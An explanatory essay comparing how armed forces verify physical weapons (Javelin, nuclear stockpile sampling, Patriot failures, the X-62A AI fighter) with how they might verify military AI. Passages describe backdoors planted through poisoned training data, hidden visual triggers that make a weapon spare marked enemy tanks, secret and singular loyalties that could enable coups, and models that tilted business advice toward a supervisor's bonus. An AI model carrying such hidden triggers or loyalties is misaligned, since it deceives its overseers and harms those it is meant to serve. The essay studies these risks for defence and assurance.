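# Verifying the behaviour and loyalty of military AI compared with physical weapons

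## What it means to verify a weapon

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Armed forces verify weapons before buying them, before issuing them to units and throughout storage, using test ranges, sampling plans and specialised agencies. They now also buy AI-enabled systems, in which a trained model does some of the work, whether or not it controls a weapon. Only part of the older practice carries over to these systems, as a comparison between a missile and a language model built for soldiers shows.

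The Javelin is an anti-tank missile that a soldier fires from the shoulder. *RTC offers new tool in stockpile reliability testing* (Barnett, 2017) describes how the US Army's Redstone Test Center tests stored Javelins. Staff pull missiles from a production lot, inspect them, and fire some on a range. They freeze and shake the rest, take them apart, and run final tests on some of the components. According to *Army researchers extend missile system shelf life* (U.S. Army, 2015), the firings and component tests both use statistical samples, and units report on every missile they fire in training or combat. Inspectors also check about 5,000 missiles a year without destroying them, according to *Success Stories* from AMRDEC, then the Army's missile research centre. New designs get their own tests. For one Javelin upgrade, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) listed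 21 planned flight tests and 16 static warhead tests.

The language model is EdgeRunner 20B, which FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (*EdgeRunner 20B*, 2025) built to run on soldiers' own devices without a network. The "20B" stands for roughly 20 billion weights, the numbers set by training that determine what the model does. A buyer who opens the file finds only these numbers and no readable instructions. So FitzGerald and colleagues tested the model by asking it 5,768 questions on infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. A second language model graded the answers against reference answers drawn mostly from official doctrine. EdgeRunner tied with or beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 in most comparisons and lost two, one of them on medicine.

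Sampling works for missiles because the copies differ slightly and faults occur at random. If 59 missiles picked at random all work, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in twenty of a large lot are duds (0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05). Copies of a model file are identical, so testing a second copy adds no information. Testers have to sample situations instead, and nobody has a complete list of situations to draw from. Thousands of good answers are evidence of how a model will handle similar questions, but much weaker evidence of how it will handle anything else.

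### Behaviour and loyalty

Behaviour here means what a system does across the situations it may meet, including rare ones. Loyalty means whose orders or interests its outputs tend to favour when these conflict, and does not imply that the system has feelings. Loyalty is hardly an issue for a Javelin missile, which flies at whatever the gunner locks on to, whoever the gunner is.

Loyalty is a concern for a system that picks targets. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) mentions that an enemy could tamper with an autonomous military system so that it spares anything carrying a certain visual marker. If the army that bought such a system tested it on a hundred unmarked vehicles, it could hit them all and pass the behaviour test, but in a war it would still spare enemy tanks painted with the marker.

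Sparing marked tanks is itself behaviour, though of a rare kind, and a loyalty that never affected behaviour would not matter. But an ordinary fault has no connection with the test plan, so more testing tends to reveal it. Someone who plants a disloyalty will make it appear only under conditions that the testers are unlikely to try, so testing on a thousand more unmarked vehicles would not reveal it.

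### The stages of military testing

Test and evaluation is the military process of trying out a system and judging the results, before and after it enters service. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, set out the traditional order of testing in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of US Air Force practice.

Developmental testing comes first. The programme office, which manages the purchase, writes a master plan with thresholds and decision points. Engineers and test crews then check parts, subsystems and finally the whole system against the specification in the contract. In the Air Force, the Air Force Test Center does this work. The Pentagon's office for developmental testing has published separate guidance for AI, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

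A system that meets its specification can still be useless to a unit in the field, so operational testing follows. Ordinary users try the system under realistic conditions, and testers assess whether those users can accomplish the mission with it. An operational test agency, separate from the programme office, runs these trials, and DOT&E reviews the plans for programmes on its oversight list. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets out the general rules. A system that fails goes back to developmental testing.

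Certification is an authority's formal decision that the evidence is good enough for a stated use. The programme manager is responsible for obtaining the certifications the rules require. Some authorities want an assurance case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for that use.

The next step is monitoring in service. For the Javelin, this consists of the yearly sampling and the firing reports. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires more for AI. The programme manager must state in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. The test organisations must help detect changes in the incoming data and support ways of returning to an earlier version if the current one misbehaves. They must also keep a set of test data that the developers never see, some of it deliberately unlike the training data.

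The National Academies' committee concluded that the traditional process, which sharply separates developmental from operational testing, was not designed for AI and fails when applied to it. The committee argued that a fielded model will certainly meet conditions that were missing from its training data, so developers must keep retraining it and testing never ends. The manual is meant to address this problem, but the version issued in December 2024 focuses on models that learn from labelled examples. It leaves out generative AI, which includes chatbots and EdgeRunner, until test procedures for it mature.

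### Written code and trained weights

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules the program follows. A missile's program might contain a line that arms the warhead only after a set time in flight, and an inspector can find that line, read it and trace what depends on it.

No line of code in a trained model states the rule it follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how such models are usually trained. A model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. During training, the model produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. Whatever rule the model learns is spread across a great many weights, and nobody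 wrote it down. Researchers still poorly understand how such models work internally, though an inspector can read the filters and interfaces around a model, which are ordinary code.

Training happens in stages, often at different companies. Pre-training on a huge body of text or images gives a base model broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains that model for a particular use, on a smaller set of examples or by rewarding the outputs that developers want. OpenAI trained the model that EdgeRunner is built on and released it to the public. FitzGerald and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1.6 million questions and answers, which they produced with other language models. One model summarised each military document, another wrote questions and answers from it, and a third passed, repaired or discarded the results. A buyer who wants to know where EdgeRunner's behaviour came from would have to examine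 OpenAI's data, the military documents and these three models. US procurement law covers part of this worry under the term "supply chain risk", which is the risk that someone could tamper with a product the government relies on or deny its function.

Updates are also harder to check. A reviewer can compare two versions of a program line by line, but the differences between two sets of weights mean little to a reader. Each retraining therefore produces a new version that testers must evaluate again, as the National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) points out. Training twice on the same data can even produce different models. FitzGerald and colleagues tested their model on six general exams, at three settings each, to see whether the military material had damaged its other abilities. In one of the 18 comparisons, on school arithmetic, it did significantly worse than the base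 model, which is about what chance alone would produce.

The usual reason for retraining is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. A model trained without examples of a certain kind of vehicle may mislabel it, and that error may then affect a decision about a target. Developers can fill gaps in the training data with simulated data, but they first have to know where the gaps are.

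### Backdoors, secret loyalties and singular loyalties

Because nobody can read the weights, tampering with them is also hard to detect. Security tools can flag a suspicious change in code, but Banerjee and Aarne note that poisoned training examples leave no obvious trace in the finished model. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to corrupt models of widely different sizes.

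Such an attack usually installs a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The marker on the tanks is a trigger. Backdoors overlap with secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions in AI systems to advance the interests of a particular person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, calls that person or group the principal. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of that paper, places secret loyalties on two scales. One is how readily the loyalty becomes active, from a model that responds only to a single password to one that constantly searches for opportunities. The other is how much freedom the model then has to act, from one fixed action to anything that would help the principal. At the narrow end of both scales, a secret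 loyalty is a backdoor that benefits the principal. At the broad end there is no trigger to find, so the investigator has to look for the aim itself. An investigation into whether a model has hidden objectives is called an alignment audit. Banerjee and Aarne thought in 2026 that models did not yet have the awareness and independence for the broad kind, but might soon.

A mild case from ordinary use shows how hard it is to decide whether a model has a secret loyalty. In July 2025, observers noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. The definition in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* requires that someone caused the loyalty on purpose, so on xAI's account Grok had none, though users would have seen the same answers whether or not anyone had intended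 the behaviour.

The term "singular loyalty" comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, and means that many AI systems openly obey one person or a small group. In one of the study's scenarios, military robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which prevails when the two conflict. An audit for hidden aims would find nothing wrong with these robots. They would also pass a test against their requirements, because the fault is in the requirements themselves.

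### Three kinds of product

What testers can establish also depends on what the model does. A model that steers a vehicle produces physical results, such as speed, height and distance from other aircraft, which testers can measure against limits they set beforehand.

A model that advises people produces text, rankings or proposals, and a person decides what to do with them. This category includes chatbots and systems that propose targets for an officer to approve. In August 2026, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added ChatGPT to its main portal for AI tools, for unclassified work (Nextgov, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). Behaviour tests for advisory models look like exams. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) contains questions about military rules, such as when a soldier may engage a target or how to treat detainees. The twenty models tested, most of them now old, averaged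 between 81 and 95 per cent. A refusal to answer counts as a failure, because the few refusals tend to occur in the situations with the gravest consequences.

An exam of this kind is a poor test of whom the advice favours. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, tested whom models favour in a business setting. They asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut an investment, and varied both whom the model reported to (the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor) and whether profits were about to miss the target for the chief executive's bonus. When the bonus was at risk, the recommended cuts grew by 8.1 percentage points of the budget for models reporting to the chief executive and 4.3 points for those reporting to the auditor. The gap is modest and statistically borderline, and three of the eight models, all small or older, showed no significant response to the bonus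 even when reporting to the chief executive. A follow-up on four models gives stronger evidence, with a shift of 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the supervisor and 4.2 when it belonged to a colleague. Nobody had planted this tendency or asked for it. Any single recommendation could pass as sound advice, and So and Imas detected the tendency only because they put the same case to models with different supervisors.

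An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Testers must therefore settle in advance what an officer would otherwise judge on the spot. The loyalty of such weapons is a political matter as well as a military one, because soldiers can refuse an order and the machines that replace them may not. Forethought counts soldiers' reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders among the crucial checks on power in history, and the argument that military AI could make a coup possible starts from the possible loss of that check.

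## Nuclear warheads and the Patriot missile: testing hardware and ordinary software

The US Navy had barely tested its Mark 14 submarine torpedo when it entered the Second World War. Torpedoes were expensive, so the Navy ran its trials with practice heads, which weighed less than the real warhead. It had tried its secret magnetic exploder against a real hull only twice, in 1926, and one of the two torpedoes did not go off.

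From December 1941 submarine captains reported torpedoes that passed under ships, exploded early or hit the hull without exploding. The Bureau of Ordnance, which had developed the weapon, tended to blame the crews. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine fire several torpedoes through a fishing net off Western Australia, and the holes showed that they ran about 11 feet too deep. In August 1943 crews in Hawaii fired torpedoes at an underwater cliff and recovered a dud. They then used a crane to drop dummy warheads with working exploders onto a steel plate. When the warheads landed squarely, as in a perfect shot, about seven in ten exploders failed because the impact jammed the firing pin. The Navy could have run these cheap trials in peacetime.

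The Mark 14's faults were in its design, so almost any copy would have shown them. Armed forces need sampling to find faults that manufacturing errors or age cause in only some copies.

### Sampling the nuclear stockpile

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in the early 1990s and has since checked its weapons largely by taking some of them apart. Sandia Lab News' *Stockpile surveillance program overview*, from the early 2000s, describes the routine at Sandia, the national laboratory that engineers most of the non-nuclear parts. Each year staff randomly selected 11 weapons of each of the nine types in the stockpile, or about 100 in all.

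Technicians at the Pantex plant in Texas dismantled and inspected the 11 weapons. Eight typically went to a laboratory there for more than 400 tests, some at the coldest and hottest temperatures in the weapon's specification. The technicians tested certain parts, such as batteries and explosive components, to destruction. At least three weapons of each type went on flight tests without their nuclear payload, dropped from aircraft or launched on missiles. In current flight tests, according to the Department of Energy (2024), substitute materials and measuring instruments replace the nuclear materials. The flights also test the aircraft or missile that carries the weapon, the crew and the procedures.

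Technicians do less of this testing on the nuclear parts themselves. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2006), an American campaign group, they destructively took apart the nuclear components of one weapon of each type per year.

When a test reveals an anomaly, an engineer decides whether it could affect safety or reliability. If it could, a team traces the cause, works out the consequences and recommends a remedy. This work can take several years. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories assess the whole stockpile every year, and their conclusions go to the President.

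The number of samples comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the warheads of one type has a defect. A warhead drawn at random is then sound with probability 1 − *p*. In a large stock, removing one warhead hardly changes the proportions among the rest, so the next is also sound with probability 1 − *p*, and the chance that both are sound is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*). For *n* warheads the chance is

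(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a defect affects a fraction *p* of the stock and inspectors sample *n* weapons, the probability that they miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Two years of sampling give *n* = 22. For a defect in a tenth of the stock, the probability of missing it is 0.9^22, or about 0.098, so the inspectors find it about nine times in ten. *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* (Raboin, 2013), a guide for staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, calls this the 90/90/2 rule, and *Weapons surveillance* (Coggeshall, 2021) reports the same standard at Los Alamos.

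The formula gives these chances of finding defects of different sizes:

| Warheads sampled | Defect in 10% of stock | Defect in 5% | Defect in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (one year) | 69% | 43% | 10% |
| 22 (two years) | 90% | 68% | 20% |
| 110 (ten years) | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 67% |

Sampling finds common defects quickly and rare ones slowly. Inspectors need 230 samples, or about 21 years at 11 a year, for a 90 per cent chance of finding a defect that affects one warhead in a hundred. Defects of any kind seem to be uncommon. Jeanloz's *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship* shows an analysis in which the chance of finding a flaw in a given weapon was 0.26 per cent when it was new and 1 per cent after 20 years.

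The calculation assumes that staff choose the warheads at random. If they took all 22 from one depot, they would learn little about damage from damp at another. The calculation also assumes that inspecting a defective warhead always reveals the defect. If inspection reveals it in only half of the defective warheads examined, the effective *p* falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the chance of finding the defect in two years falls from 90 to 68 per cent. If no test in the programme can reveal the defect, the chance is zero, however many warheads the technicians open.

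A saboteur could exploit the second assumption. The Department of Energy has a separate programme, Nuclear Enterprise Assurance, to manage the risk that someone subverts the weapons or the means of designing, making and testing them. Sampling cannot show whether the right people are using a warhead. Governments rely on locks and guards for that.

Small stocks need a different formula, because each draw changes the odds for the next. If two weapons in a stock of 20 are defective and 11 are sampled, the chance that both defective ones are among the nine left unopened is (9 × 8) / (20 × 19), or 19 per cent. Raboin's table gives 11 as the sample size for a stock of 20, so the miss rate in this case is nearly double the rule's intended rate. In *Sample sizes for confidence limits for reliability*, Darby found a similar problem at Sandia, where one technique underestimated the number of samples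 needed. The error mattered only for small stocks.

Raboin also objects to the "2" in 90/90/2, the number of years over which samples are counted. If the laboratories drew nine weapons a year instead of 11 but counted over three years, they would have 27 samples and a 94 per cent chance of finding the defect, so a programme that tested fewer weapons each year would appear better. Descriptions of the rule vary. Fernandez (2011), in *The Transition of the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Towards Nuclear-Zero*, gives the period as three years, while NTI's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons* gives 13 tests a year over two years.

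Sandia later moved away from a fixed random draw. In Sandia Lab News' *New Integrated Stockpile Evaluation program*, managers said that years of sampling had probably found most of the prominent defects, and that they would now choose samples to fill gaps in what they knew about ageing. But Fernandez quotes a 2009 warning from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, that surveillance was "becoming inadequate".

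None of this tests the nuclear explosion. Even when the United States still carried out nuclear tests, there were too few to support a statistical claim, as the National Academies pointed out. According to Raboin, the laboratories enter the reliability of the nuclear package as 1 when they report to the Pentagon. They rely instead on comparing margin with uncertainty. Suppose a stage of the weapon works only if some quantity reaches about 3 units, and the quantity averages 8 in practice. The margin is 5. If both figures have a standard deviation of 1, the combined uncertainty is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is about 3.5. Raboin treats a ratio above 3 as grounds for high confidence and one below 2 as grounds for more work.

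The method depends on physicists knowing which quantity matters and roughly where failure begins. Nobody can yet name such a quantity for a language model.

### The clock error at Dhahran

The Patriot is an American air defence system that uses radar to track incoming aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at them. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, traced the failure to the way the Patriot's computer handled time.

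After the radar first detects a missile, the computer predicts where the missile will be when the radar next scans for it. It multiplies the missile's speed by the time elapsed and opens a "range gate" around the predicted spot. It then ignores everything outside the gate, so the system loses the missile if the prediction is too far off.

The computer's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the program multiplied this count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. Computers store fractions in binary, where one tenth has endless digits (0.000110011001100...), as one third does in decimal. The Patriot's registers held only 24 bits, so the program cut off the remaining digits. The stored value was too small by about 0.0000000954, judging from GAO's figures.

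A hundred hours contain 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second. Multiplying that by the error in each tenth shows that the clock was about 0.34 seconds slow. GAO put the Scud's speed at 3,750 miles per hour, or roughly 1,680 metres per second, so the gate would be 575 metres out of place. GAO's table gives 687 metres, which implies a faster missile. Both figures are several times the 137 metres that GAO gives for 20 hours of running, when the target was already outside the gate.

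A slow clock could have been harmless. The prediction uses the time between two radar readings, and if both readings are late by almost the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of the error. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explains that the errors did not cancel because programmers adapting the software for the war had added a more accurate time conversion, but not everywhere it was needed. The program therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

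The Patriot's designers planned a mobile system that would shoot at Soviet aircraft in Europe and stay only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf it stood still and ran for days, longer than anyone had expected, guarding airfields and ports against much faster targets.

On 11 February, two weeks before the Scud attack at Dhahran, the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50 per cent, where tracking fails, after about 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials had not calculated this because they assumed that no crew would run a battery for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The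 battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud came, and the new software arrived the next day.

Testing a random sample of Patriots, as Sandia did with warheads, would not have helped. Every unit with that version of the program had the same error, so testers could have found it by running a single unit for long enough. Twenty-two units tested for eight hours each would all have kept tracking their targets.

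*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, uses the Patriot to argue that such accidents often stem from how armed forces buy software. If operators can comment only at the final tests, it is too late to change the basic design, and weaknesses that emerge in the field are harder to correct. This argument fits the Patriot's original design better than it fits the Army's conduct during the war. The Army changed the software six times during the conflict and had a correction ready five days after the Israeli data came in, but delivering it to Dhahran took another ten days. The fault was also harder to notice because American commanders, unlike the Israelis, refused to attach data recorders, which they feared might shut the system down.

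After the attack, investigators could find the cause because people had written the program in instructions that others could read. GAO's staff examined the tracking and engagement routines, down to the machine instructions that produced the error, and checked the Army's correction by repeating the key calculations. The Army also ran an endurance test to see whether running the system for long periods caused other problems. The same correction then worked on every Patriot that received it. A trained flight controller, such as those the US Air Force has flown on its X-62A test aircraft, contains no faulty instruction of this kind that an engineer could find and replace.

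### The aircraft shot down in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. These failures were harder to attribute to the software, because it seems to have worked largely as its developers intended.

On 22 March a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's radar display had shown an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight towards it. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. The Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. Its criteria were very broad because they drew on such missiles from all over the world, and the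 descending Tornado met them.

The aircraft should have answered the signal with a coded reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and that the aircrew had no warning of it. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew did not have a full picture of the airspace. They had about one minute to decide. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

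On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as reported in CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*. This time more people had looked at the target, but operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook it for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

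The Patriot did well at its main task in this war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection. Patriots engaged all nine, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile engaged. The board called the system's operation largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

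The board reckoned that Patriots had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone. The formula for warheads gives a rough idea of the testing needed to rule out such an error. To be 95 per cent sure that a system misidentifies a friendly aircraft less than once in a million encounters, testers need about three million encounters without a mistake, since 0.999999^3,000,000 is about 0.05. Those encounters would also have to resemble real ones, including faulty transponders and missing codes. Many exercises had already shown that the identification system performed poorly, and the board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it.

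The Defense Science Board's later study, *Test and Evaluation* (2024), distinguished verification from validation, which checks that a system performs as intended. A Patriot that exactly applied its criteria for identifying missiles would pass verification and still shoot at the Tornado. The British board thought those criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

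Readable rules also helped here, because the board could compare the criteria with the Tornado's flight path and see that they matched. That left no reason to suspect that someone had tampered with the battery. But code was only one part of the chain of events. The Defense Science Board found that the data were often too limited to establish the exact causes, and CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, described them as a complex mix of human and machine failures. Inspecting the program would not have revealed that a transponder had lost power or that a crew had only a minute to think.

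### Proving that software is correct

Testing a program means running it on some of the inputs it might receive. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers. Another program, the proof checker, examines each step of the proof and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

Suppose the Army had required the computed time in the Patriot at Dhahran to stay within 0.05 seconds of the true time. The error grows by about 0.0034 seconds an hour, so it is 0.027 seconds after eight hours, and an eight-hour test would pass. An attempt to prove that the system meets the requirement for every running time up to 100 hours would fail, because the error exceeds 0.05 seconds after about fourteen and a half hours. The failed proof would have exposed the fault without anyone having to think of running a Patriot for four days.

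A proof would have exposed the Patriot's fault only if the requirement had specified 100 hours of continuous operation. The designers expected the system to run for a few hours at a time. If they had asked for a proof covering eight hours, the proof would have been valid, but the battery at Dhahran would still have failed to track the Scud after running for 100 hours.

Until recently such proofs were too expensive for most software. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, an operating system kernel, which controls what every other program on the computer may do. Researchers in Australia completed the proof in 2009. It covers some 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years. It shows that the code meets its specification, assuming that the hardware and a few other components work properly. The US defence research agency DARPA later had engineers install seL4 on an unmanned helicopter.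 Hired hackers started with control of one of the helicopter's less critical programs but could not reach the flight controls from there.

AI models can now write such proofs too, which makes them easier to produce, but a proof can cover much less than the one for seL4 does. For example, an AI model might prove that a library (ready-made code that other programs use) cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That proof would not establish whether the library computes the right answer or what happens with larger inputs.

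The checker will reject any false step in such a proof, so the buyer does not have to trust the AI that wrote it. But the buyer still has to understand the statement that the AI proved, because a careless or dishonest author can supply a valid proof of something weaker than the buyer needs.

Nobody knows how to state many military requirements mathematically. Programmers could prove that a Patriot applies its criteria for anti-radiation missiles without error. But to prove that it fires only at anti-radiation missiles, they would need a mathematical description that distinguishes every such missile from every aircraft using only what the radar receives. The criteria used in 2003 were an attempt at such a description, but the Tornado aircraft also met them.

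Researchers can prove some properties of trained models. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of small neural networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. Those networks took in a handful of numbers, such as the distance, speed and direction of the other aircraft, so the researchers could state exactly which situations each property covered. A model that detects tanks in photographs takes in millions of pixels, and nobody has a definition of a tank in terms of pixels. "Serves the lawful government" is even harder to define. Engineers can, however, prove things about the ordinary code around a model, for instance that the computer sends no firing command without an officer's authorisation, whatever the model's output.

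## The X-62A: testing an AI that flies a fighter aircraft

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter on which the US Air Force tests AI pilots. Ordinary code surrounds the trained model to keep the aircraft within safe limits. The aircraft is also called VISTA, short for Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft, because engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft. The Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California has used it for more than two decades. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, upgrades in 2022 gave it enough computing power to run trained models.

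### From simulated to real dogfights

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to build trust in AI for air combat. The programme started with the dogfight, a close fight between aircraft within sight of each other. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains that DARPA chose it because human pilots must master dogfighting before moving on to more complicated missions. Eight teams entered programs in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between simulated F-16s. In August 2020 the winning program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator.

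The winner and several other entries had learned to fight by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program called an agent tries control movements in a simulator and scores points for good results, such as reaching a position from which it can fire. An algorithm then adjusts the agent's weights to make high-scoring movements more likely. The agents that later flew the X-62A had trained on "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. At first these simulations left out the aircraft's structural limits, so an agent could win with a turn that would have broken a real F-16. Developers added the limits before the first flight.

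AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, on 12 flights that DARPA shared with an Air Force laboratory. The agents used simulated weapons against simulated opponents. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes engineers switching between DARPA's software and the laboratory's in minutes. They could also update an agent with data from one flight and fly it again within hours. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major problems, but some differences from the simulated results.

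In September 2023 the X-62A fought a real F-16 with a human pilot. The AI agents began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacks. In the last stage the two aircraft flew nose to nose and came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports a total of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software in less than a year. The number of changed lines is a poor measure of how much the agents changed, because retraining can alter a model's behaviour without any change to the code.

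Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could disconnect the agent at any time, but they never had to during the dogfights. That is good evidence that the agents flew safely in those fights. Officials classified the results, so the public does not know how well the agents fought. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said in December 2023 that in DARPA's tests of crewed against uncrewed fighters "the AI wins routinely", but he did not make clear whether he meant real flights or simulations.

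More is known about what the developers measured beforehand. Shield AI, one of the companies that built the agents, lists its standards in *Autonomy for the World*. An agent had to make a kill in more than 90 per cent of fights in which it attacked and lose fewer than 10 per cent of those in which it defended. The company also measured how smoothly the agent flew and how accurately it aimed the gun. Reasons for breaking off a fight included going below 10,000 feet and coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

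DARPA also studied whether pilots trusted the AI, partly by recording their physical responses in jets fitted with sensors. A pilot can be calm and still be wrong to trust the AI, so these measurements don't show whether it is reliable. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003, for example, had learned in training to trust their system.

According to a Pentagon summary quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the team trained and tested the agents to obey combat training rules and keep a clear line of fire. It did this "in advance of formal verification methods", meaning nobody had proved the agents would always comply. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists what the X-62A leaves out: real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and any mission other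 than air-to-air combat. The agents also never had to identify the enemy, since each dogfight was against a single aircraft known in advance.

### Conventional code as a safety layer

Engineers could let unproven agents fly a real fighter because an older system could override them. The X-62A's "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every test had therefore counted as "low risk", or no more dangerous than flying an F-16 normally. The trips work the same way whatever is flying the aircraft, so a new version of an agent does not require new trips.

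A trip ends the test, which is a nuisance if the aircraft has to fly close to a limit for some time. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the X-62A. Their code repeatedly calculates what would happen if it took over at once and flew a safe manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. The smallest margin to any limit during that imagined turn is *h*. The code then mixes the pilot's command with the safe one:

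command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × safe command, where *λ* = e^(−*βh*)

Engineers choose *β*, which sets how early the code intervenes. If *β* is 1, a margin of 3 units gives the safe command a weight of 5 per cent, so the pilot hardly notices it. At a margin of 1 unit the weight is 37 per cent, and at zero it is 100 per cent. The pilot could be a person or an AI agent, because the formula takes only a command from the pilot.

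In five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break the limits. Over 14 test runs, the aircraft never crossed an altitude limit or an airspace boundary. It did exceed the g-force limit by fractions of a g, because the code used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to a command. The mathematical guarantee holds for that model, which also ignores wind, and applies to the real aircraft only to the extent that the model matches it. The flights suggest that the model was accurate enough for the altitude limits.

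Keeping a safe distance from another aircraft is harder than keeping a safe altitude, because the other aircraft moves too. Singletary and colleagues left this problem for future work. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports a version that steered an aircraft flown by a learned controller away from another aircraft, but only in simulation. In the 2023 dogfights, separation seems to have depended on the agents' training, the 1,000-foot rule and the safety pilots.

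Instruments can measure altitude and separation, but whether an aircraft is hostile is a judgement. Conventional code could block a missile launch outside an approved zone or without an officer's permission. Inside the zone and with permission, the same code would let the agent fire at a friendly aircraft. It also would not stop an agent that let certain enemy aircraft escape, whether through poor training or because of a hidden trigger, since that agent could fly perfectly without coming near a limit.

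### Why learned behaviour is harder to test

Testers of an ordinary aircraft compare its performance with a specification. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that its committee repeatedly heard how difficult it is to write such a specification for AI, and calls the question of what requirements to test against a "fundamental and persistent challenge".

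A 2025 episode shows how hard it is to specify in advance how an AI should fly. In a project called Have Remy, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained agents to dodge missiles and tested at least five of the agents on the X-62A against simulated missiles. Aerospace America, an engineering magazine, reports that one agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which made the crew float out of their seats. A human pilot would have banked left and pulled. The agent's turn would be acceptable if the specification left the method of turning open, but not if it required turns that a wingman could anticipate. Someone has to think of that requirement before the flight, along with every other requirement that human pilots meet without being told.

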